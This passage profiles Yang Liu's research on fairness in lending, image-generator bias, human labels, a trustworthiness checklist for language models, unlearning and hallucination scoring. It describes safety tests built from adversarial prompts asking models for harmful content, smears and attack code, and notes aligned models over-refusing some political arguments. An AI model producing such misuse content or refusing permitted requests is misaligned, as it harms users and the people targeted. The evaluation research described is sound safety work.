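The paper examines two common fairness rules. Demographic parity requires equal approval rates for both groups, and equality of opportunity requires equal approval rates among the qualified members of each.

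A simplified example shows why the effect of such a rule depends on how people respond. Without the rule, the lender approves 60% of group A and 40% of group B. With it, the lender approves 50% of each. If approval helps people qualify later, 70% of approved people and 50% of refused people in group A are qualified in the next round, compared with 50% and 30% in group B. In the other case, the figures for approved and refused people are swapped within each group.

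| Effect of approval | Qualified without the rule | Qualified with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Leg-up | A 62%, B 38% | A 60%, B 40% |
| Lack of motivation | A 58%, B 42% | A 60%, B 40% |

Group B stays behind in both cases, but the rule narrows the gap from 24 points to 20 in the first and widens it from 16 to 20 in the second. In the first case, approval helps people, so approving more of group A would add to its lead. In the second, approval makes people complacent, so approving more of group A would shrink its lead, and the rule prevents this. Zhang and colleagues proved the general result for groups that have the same score distributions but respond differently to decisions.

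If the score distributions differ, either rule can create a gap between groups that would otherwise end up equal. Zhang and colleagues suggest supporting people after the decision, whether or not the lender approved them, because raising any group's chance of becoming or staying qualified always raises the share of that group that is qualified in the long run.

They also ran simulations that started from real FICO credit scores of white and Black Americans. When approval helped applicants and both groups responded alike, demographic parity generally led to equal repayment rates, while equality of opportunity sometimes increased the gap. But the scores came from a single point in time, so the researchers tried out many possible reactions to a decision without observing any. A regulator would need to know which effect dominates before using the result.

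### Grants for studying how people respond

Liu's largest announced grant was meant to supply some of that missing evidence. In 2021 he received $1 million for a project called "Fairness in Machine Learning with Human in the Loop", with $625,000 from the National Science Foundation (NSF) and $375,000 from Amazon, according to UC Santa Cruz's *Computer scientist Yang Liu wins $1M grant for research on fairness*. NSF (2021) lists it among that year's eleven awards for fairness in AI. Liu led the project, and his co-leaders were Ming Yin of Purdue, Mingyan Liu of Michigan and Parinaz Naghizadeh of Ohio State, according to Purdue University.

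The team planned an online game in which participants would apply for loans, receive a decision with feedback, and improve their profiles before the next round. Liu told the university that research on static datasets "does not address the dynamic interaction between people and AI". In keeping with the recourse idea, he also wanted refused applicants to hear which change would help.

In 2022 he won an NSF CAREER award, a grant for early-career researchers. It covers further studies with human subjects in areas such as financial services and recommendation systems. In UC Santa Cruz's *Computer scientist Yang Liu wins NSF CAREER award*, he called the data that a model generates after deployment "the missing part in most of the ongoing discussions". This was fairer as a comment on evidence than on theory, where it was a little strong, since Zhang and colleagues had already cited more than a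 dozen papers on how decisions change the people they affect. Other funders listed on a UC Santa Cruz group page include the Office of Naval Research and DARPA's SCORE program.

### Testing image generators for bias

Liu also had a smaller part in a project on programs that make pictures from written descriptions. He was the fourth of five authors on *T2IAT* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which his Santa Cruz colleague Xin Eric Wang led. Earlier tests mostly counted the men and women in generated pictures, which often meant paying people to label them. *T2IAT* automated the comparison.

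They asked the image generator Stable Diffusion for "a person studying science", then replaced "person" with words such as "woman" or "man". A second program, CLIP, turned each picture into a list of numbers so they could measure whether the neutral pictures were more similar to the male or the female ones. They did the same for art and compared the results. Other tests used pleasant and unpleasant words in place of male and female ones.

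Four of the eight tests gave statistically significant results. The generator associated pleasantness more with flowers than with insects, and more with straight people than with gay people. It associated careers with men more than it did family. It also associated pleasantness more with dark skin than with light skin, the reverse of the usual stereotype.

UC Santa Cruz's *Researchers’ tool finds bias in state-of-the-art generative AI model* (2023) also reported a link between science and men. The automated test doesn't support that, because a difference as large as the one measured would arise by chance about 20% of the time if there were no link. But three students who looked at a small sample judged 75% of the science pictures to be closer to "male", compared with 30% of the art pictures. The news story may therefore be right, and the automated test may have failed to detect something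 that people noticed. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that CLIP may also have biases.

### Do language models still need human labels?

Liu (2023) argued in *The Importance of Human-Labeled Data in the Era of LLMs*, a paper he wrote alone, that human labels had become more important even though language models learn mostly from unlabeled internet text and can label data cheaply themselves. Xin Wang, by contrast, told the university the same year that he wanted "to get rid of this human annotating process".

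The first is accuracy. Liu cited a comparison in which GPT-4 judged whether reviews were positive or negative with 93% accuracy, against 95.3% for trained workers. The gap is small, and the figures came from Toloka, which runs a labeling platform. He also cited a study in which ChatGPT did better than ordinary crowd workers. His point about checking is more persuasive. Buyers of human labels have developed safeguards such as spot checks and incentive payments, and he worried that low cost would lead people to trust machine labels without similar safeguards.

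Alignment also depends on human judgment. Developers ask people to rank a model's answers or write better ones, then train the model on the results. These labels contain errors too. Using an automated detector, Liu found a conversation in Anthropic's published training data that was marked harmless even though it contained instructions for making a Molotov cocktail. The example suggests that software can help check human labels. He also wanted finer labels, for separate kinds of harm and for regions with different standards.

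Another proposal was to keep disagreements between annotators instead of settling them by vote. If four of six annotators call an answer toxic, the model should learn "67%" rather than "yes", which might make it less overconfident. Six people give only a rough figure, though, because even if the public were evenly split, at least four of six annotators would say "toxic" about a third of the time.

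Two later papers offer some support for the argument. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) found that researchers still relied mostly on people when reliability mattered. *DALL* (2026), which presents a labeling system that combines language models with human experts, describes fully automated labels as often unreliable. But part of its evidence concerns GPT-3.5, a 2022 model that small classifiers could soon beat after training on a few expert labels. *DALL* shows that some designers still want human checks in 2026, though it is weak evidence of how accurately the best current models label data.

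Training on machine-made data carries a separate risk called model collapse, in which models that learn from earlier models' output gradually lose the variety of the original data. *Hands-On Tutorial* (2024) lists it among the limitations of labeling with language models. Developers therefore have a reason to keep using human-made data, but they may not need to hire more annotators, since they can reuse what people have already written. The risk is also lower where a program can check the generated answers, for instance by running code against tests, and discard the bad ones. Liu returned to the subject in a 2026 paper on models trained on their own output.

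His argument is strongest where no program can check the answer. Whether a reply is considerate, or how much violence a country will tolerate in what its citizens read, depends on what people think. A model may learn to predict their answers very well, but checking its predictions requires asking people.

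## What did he do at ByteDance Research, and what is his role now?

In the same year that Liu made his case for human labels, he was also at ByteDance Research, working on ways to test and correct language models with fewer human labels. Three papers from August 2023 to February 2024 list that affiliation, one with an address in San Jose, California. None gives his job title, and a job title found online may belong to the ByteDance security engineer who shares his name.

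His closest collaborator there was Yuanshun Yao, who led a survey of model testing with him and was first author of their paper on unlearning. Jean-Francois Ton worked on the survey and on a later paper about false answers. Hang Li was the survey's last author. Li's undated abstract *Bytedance's Responsible AI* identifies him as director of Toutiao AI Lab and lists openness, accountability, fairness, privacy and security as the company's principles.

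### A checklist for testing language models

In *Trustworthy LLMs* (2023), Liu, Yao and colleagues list what a developer should check before releasing a model. They chose topics by reading earlier research and considering how many applications and users a failure would hurt. The list has seven categories and 29 sub-categories, and they don't claim it is complete.

| Category | Sub-categories |
|---|---|
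| Reliability | Misinformation, hallucination (inventing false content), inconsistency, miscalibration (misplaced confidence), sycophancy |
| Safety | Violence, unlawful conduct, harms to minors, adult content, mental health issues, privacy violation |
| Fairness | Injustice, stereotype bias, preference bias, disparate performance |
| Resistance to misuse | Propaganda, cyberattacks, social engineering, leaking copyrighted content |
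| Explainability and reasoning | Lack of interpretability, limited logical reasoning, limited causal reasoning |
| Social norms | Toxicity, unawareness of emotions, cultural insensitivity |
| Robustness | Prompt attacks, paradigm and distribution shifts, interventional effect (changing the data a model later learns from), poisoning attacks |

The team tested models on eight topics: hallucination, general safety, gender stereotypes, miscalibration, misuse, copyright, causal reasoning and typing errors. The six models, listed roughly from least to most aligned according to their developers, were the original GPT-3, Meta's OPT-1.3B, an aligned GPT-3, Google's FLAN-T5, ChatGPT and GPT-4.

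For the safety test, the researchers started with conversations published by Anthropic in which people had tried to provoke a model into harmful answers. The aligned GPT-3 extracted keywords, and the researchers cleaned the list by hand. The same model then wrote the test questions from instructions such as "Write an unethical question that involves revenge." They chose this model because the original GPT-3 couldn't follow such instructions and ChatGPT was worse at writing offensive questions.

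They put 984 of these questions to all six models and used GPT-4 to check each answer for harmful, dangerous, unethical, illegal or hostile content. A model's score was the percentage of its answers that passed. More aligned models generally scored higher, and ChatGPT and GPT-4 came close to 100%.

The survey also calls this score a refusal rate, but an irrelevant answer would pass too. GPT-4 also graded its own answers. Liu and colleagues audited the results by hand and acknowledged that treating a stronger model's judgments as ground truth was a shortcut.

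To test for misuse, the team asked the models for smears against celebrities, recruitment posts for terrorism and code for cyberattacks. The two unaligned models did better than the aligned GPT-3 and FLAN-T5, but this was because their answers were unrelated nonsense. Liu and colleagues concluded that teaching a model to follow instructions without also making it trustworthy can do more harm than leaving it unaligned.

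The more aligned models were also more willing to argue for political opinions that the survey calls extreme and harmful, such as the view that all welfare programs should end. Many people would object to a model that refused to argue for that view, so a higher refusal rate isn't clearly better here.

Alignment had no obvious effect on copying. Given 350 characters from the first Harry Potter book, GPT-4 continued with nearly the original text 18% of the time, compared with almost 20% for the original GPT-3. On 361 questions that invited a stereotype about women, models declined to pick one only 30% to 60% of the time. The survey is inconsistent about GPT-4's results on these questions. According to the main text, refusals rose with alignment, but according to a caption, GPT-4 did especially poorly.

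The team also reused the safety questions as training data. After they trained GPT-2, a small older model, on 433 questions with acceptable answers, GPT-4 rated its answers better than the untrained version's on 71% of test questions and worse on 13%. GPT-4 had also judged which training answers were acceptable, so part of this gain may only reflect how GPT-4 rates answers.

All of these scores are for models from 2023, so they are weak evidence about current ones. But in newer evaluations, too, improvement in one area doesn't carry over to others. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) compared models before and after training to reason step by step. Accuracy on one set of mathematics problems rose from 49.8% to 70.8%, while a safety score fell from 80% to 20%. A privacy score fell from 77.6% to 17.3%, even though the prompts included examples of refusing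 to disclose personal data. The safety figures come from models that learned from a stronger model's output and the privacy figures from models trained on worked examples, so they don't show a single model getting worse at both.

The checklist has remained more useful than the scores. *Trustworthy LLMs* (2026), from the MIT AI Risk Repository, presents it as the 30th framework in the repository's collection of AI risk lists.

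### Teaching a model to forget

The survey left open whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual training on answers that people write and rank, is the best way to align a model. In *Large Language Model Unlearning*, Yao, Xu and Liu (2023) proposed a method that takes fewer resources and needs only bad answers, which developers can collect from user complaints or by prompting the model to produce them.

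Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it no longer shows the influence of chosen data or behavior, without retraining it from scratch. Researchers who work on classifiers usually want the result to match a model that never saw the data. Training such a language model for comparison takes too much computation. Yao and colleagues therefore set the looser goal of making the model's output on the chosen prompts differ as much as possible from the unwanted answers, while keeping its other answers the same.

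They adjust the model's parameters, θ, in small steps:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\epsilon_1\nabla L_{\text{fgt}}-\epsilon_2\nabla L_{\text{rdn}}-\epsilon_3\nabla L_{\text{nor}}$$

Each ∇ gives the direction in which a loss rises fastest, and the constants ε set how much each loss counts.

- *L*<sub>fgt</sub> is the ordinary training loss on the unwanted answers with its sign reversed, so reducing it makes those answers less likely. This is gradient ascent, the opposite of normal training.
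- *L*<sub>rdn</sub> is the loss for answering the same prompts with irrelevant text taken from ordinary data. It gives the model something grammatical to say instead.
- *L*<sub>nor</sub> measures how far the model's word probabilities on ordinary prompts have moved from those of the original model.

Gradient ascent has no natural stopping point because the loss has no upper limit. The loss on a word is minus the logarithm of its probability, so it is 0.7 at a probability of 50%, 4.6 at 1% and 9.2 at 0.01%. The updates can keep changing the model long after a word has become very unlikely. Stopping early doesn't solve the problem. In a trial on OPT-1.3B, the loss on harmful answers had passed 60 after about 200 batches of examples, yet the model still gave harmful replies. After about 1,000 batches, it answered harmful prompts with blank space or gibberish, but it also answered ordinary questions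 with nonsense, which the third term is there to prevent.

Yao and colleagues tested unlearning for three purposes: stopping harmful replies, removing the text of a Harry Potter book, and reducing false answers. The table gives their results for Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on prompts they had not used for unlearning. Tokens are the words and word fragments a model produces.

| Unwanted output | Before | After, without random answers | After, all three terms | Unique tokens, before | Unique tokens, after all three |
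|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies | 51.5% | 1% | 3% | 36% | 17% |
| Harry Potter text | 81% | 0% | 1% | 68% | 0.7% |
| False answers | 45.5% | 8.5% | 8.5% | 47% | 0.5% |

The last column shows a drawback, which is that the model mostly repeated a single character for the book and the false answers. Yao and colleagues expected this, since a model trained only on bad answers can't learn what a good one looks like. They argue that a developer with little money should stop the harm first, because "It takes years to build trust and only seconds to destroy." That is reasonable when somebody asks how to hurt people, but a blank reply could harm someone who needs help.

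The result for false answers is the weakest of the three. The questions to forget came from a collection designed to mislead, while the ordinary questions were more straightforward. The model doesn't learn any facts. As Yao and colleagues point out, it only has to tell the two kinds of question apart and stop answering one of them.

They compared their method with RLHF on OPT-1.3B, where unlearning took about 2% of RLHF's computing time. On 200 unseen harmful prompts, the original model gave harmful replies to 53%. RLHF reduced this to 7.5%, unlearning with all three terms to 7%, and unlearning without the random answers to 3%. The difference between 7% and 7.5% is one prompt. Unlearning without the random answers did better, but only 10% of the tokens in its replies were unique, compared with 88% after RLHF. The paper's claim of "better alignment performance" therefore depends on counting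 gibberish replies as aligned.

Yao and colleagues avoided most of this problem in a variant that replaced the random answers with the sentence "I can't assist it". The harmful rate was also 3%, and 82% of the tokens were unique.

### Is the unlearned material really gone?

Yao and colleagues tested the model's replies to new prompts of the same kind. They didn't try to recover the forgotten material, which later research suggests is often possible.

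One reason is that gradient ascent doesn't reverse training. A training example's effect depends on what the model learned before and after it. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) explains that applying gradient ascent to the example later can therefore weaken one output but leave the model other ways to produce the same information. The survey cites a proof by Mavrothalassitis and colleagues that gradient ascent systematically fails to achieve forgetting in networks with far more parameters than their data requires, such as language models. In *Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning*, Pang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) also report severe instability, which they reduce by mixing ordinary examples into the forgetting step.

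In *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2027) compared twelve methods, mainly on removing hazardous knowledge. One combines gradient ascent with training on ordinary data, much as Yao and colleagues did. Multiple-choice tests often overstated success because they don't show what a model writes when it answers freely. Forgotten knowledge can also return after further training. Methods related to gradient ascent generally resisted this better when the training used some of the forgotten material, while methods that scramble the model's internal representations resisted it better when the training was on unrelated tasks.

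How much this matters depends on why someone wants the material removed. A company that wants fewer offensive replies may be satisfied if the model stops producing them. An author who wants a book removed, or a user who has withdrawn consent for personal data, wants more than that, and the 2023 tests can't show that they would get it.

### Measuring false answers without an answer key

A developer has to know which answers are false before making a model unlearn them. At Harvard, Liu had studied how to score people's answers without ground truth. *Measuring and Reducing LLM Hallucination without Gold-Standard Answers* (Wei, Yao and colleagues, 2024) addresses the same problem for language models. Jiaheng Wei and Hongyi Guo, who had both worked with Liu on label noise, did the research as interns at ByteDance.

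Their method, called FEWL, compares the answer under test with answers from several reference models. The references may not be equally knowledgeable, so FEWL estimates each one's expertise from how it handles falsehoods. Asked what happens if you eat watermelon seeds, a model such as GPT-3.5 writes a deliberately wrong answer (they are poisonous) and then a corrected one (they are not). With several such pairs for a question, reference *i* gets the score

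$$r_i=\max_k \text{sim}(h_i,\text{corrected}_k)-\max_k \text{sim}(h_i,\text{wrong}_k),\qquad \lambda_i=\frac{e^{r_i}}{\sum_j e^{r_j}}$$

where *h*<sub>i</sub> is its own answer, "sim" is a measure of similarity in meaning, and λ<sub>i</sub> is its weight. Suppose reference A's answer has a similarity of 0.8 to the corrected answer and 0.3 to the wrong one, while B's figures are 0.5 and 0.6. Then *r* is 0.5 for A and −0.1 for B, and their weights are about 65% and 35%. If similarity runs from 0 to 1, the best possible reference gets at most 7.4 times the weight of the worst, so a reference that is badly wrong still has some influence.

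FEWL then subtracts a "laziness penalty", which is the average similarity between the answer under test and a reference's answers to neighboring questions. A model that names red, green and blue as the primary colors of both digital screens and traditional painting, for example, probably doesn't understand the subject, since painters use red, yellow and blue. As in peer loss, the subtraction removes credit for agreement that has little to do with the question.

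Wei and colleagues proved that, under several assumptions, the best model gets the highest score on average. One assumption is that, once the ideal answer is fixed, a reference model's answer gives no further information about the answer under test. This assumption fails if both models learned the same misconception. Another is that a reference model's expertise is the same on every question, which is hard to reconcile with a method designed to measure how expertise varies.

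They tested FEWL on 940 questions that came with correct and hallucinated answers. The table shows how often each method scored the correct answer higher than the hallucinated one, compared with 50% for guessing.

| Method | GPT-3.5 as reference | GPT-4 as reference |
|---|---|---|
| One reference answer, no penalty | 62.9% | 65.9% |
| FEWL with equal weights | 66.9% | 69.9% |
| FEWL | 70.4% | 73.2% |
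| FEWL with weights based on the true labels | 70.5% | 73.5% |

The expertise weights add over three points and come very close to the best that weighting could achieve. But to save time, Wei and colleagues took several answers from one model instead of using several models. The experiment therefore shows that FEWL can pick out a model's better answers, but it is weaker evidence that FEWL can tell an expert model from a non-expert one.

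FEWL costs less than $0.30 per 1,000 answers. Paying a person $16 an hour to spend one minute on each would cost about $270. With GPT-4 as the reference, FEWL picks the wrong answer more than a quarter of the time, so it is better suited to comparing models over many questions than to checking a particular claim. Wei and colleagues also used it to choose training data. They trained OPT-1.3B on the answers that FEWL scored highest, and GPT-4 preferred the result to the original model 71.6% of the time. Training on answers chosen with the true labels gave 76.4%.

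### Current post and research

An undated feature from UC Santa Cruz's engineering school, Baskin Engineering, describes Liu as an associate professor. The ACL Anthology, a library of research on language processing, lists his recent papers under UC Santa Cruz alone, and dblp, a computer science bibliography, doesn't include ByteDance among his affiliations. He could still hold a second post in industry that these records don't show.

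His doctoral students include Yaxuan Wang, who joined him in 2023 and has also interned at Accenture since 2024. Wang lists three papers on unlearning with Liu from 2024 and 2025. One uses altered prompts, and another needs no data except what the model is meant to forget. Jiaheng Wei now works at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology's Guangzhou campus, and co-wrote the paper by Pang and colleagues while there.

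The Anthology also lists Liu as an author of two 2025 papers on alignment. In one, an adversarial model writes prompts that expose a second model's weaknesses, and the second model learns from its mistakes. The other finds the pattern in a model's internal activity that corresponds to refusing a request, without examining the model's output.

His group's 2026 study concerns models that learn from their own output. The 2023 survey had described the risk of a feedback loop: if a model serves some users badly, they use it less, so developers collect less data from them and the next version serves them worse. The new study tested for this loop by simulating users' reactions, because companies' data on user preferences is inaccessible. It covered three tasks and two ways of updating a model, retraining it or fine-tuning it a little at a time.

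The loop increased preference bias, a skew in what the model favors, but reduced disparate bias, the gap in how well it serves different groups. The second result goes against the survey's warning, but it may not be good for users, since the gap also narrows when the model gets worse for the groups it used to serve well. To limit bias, the researchers scored the model's outputs with a reward and rejected the poor ones before the next round of training.
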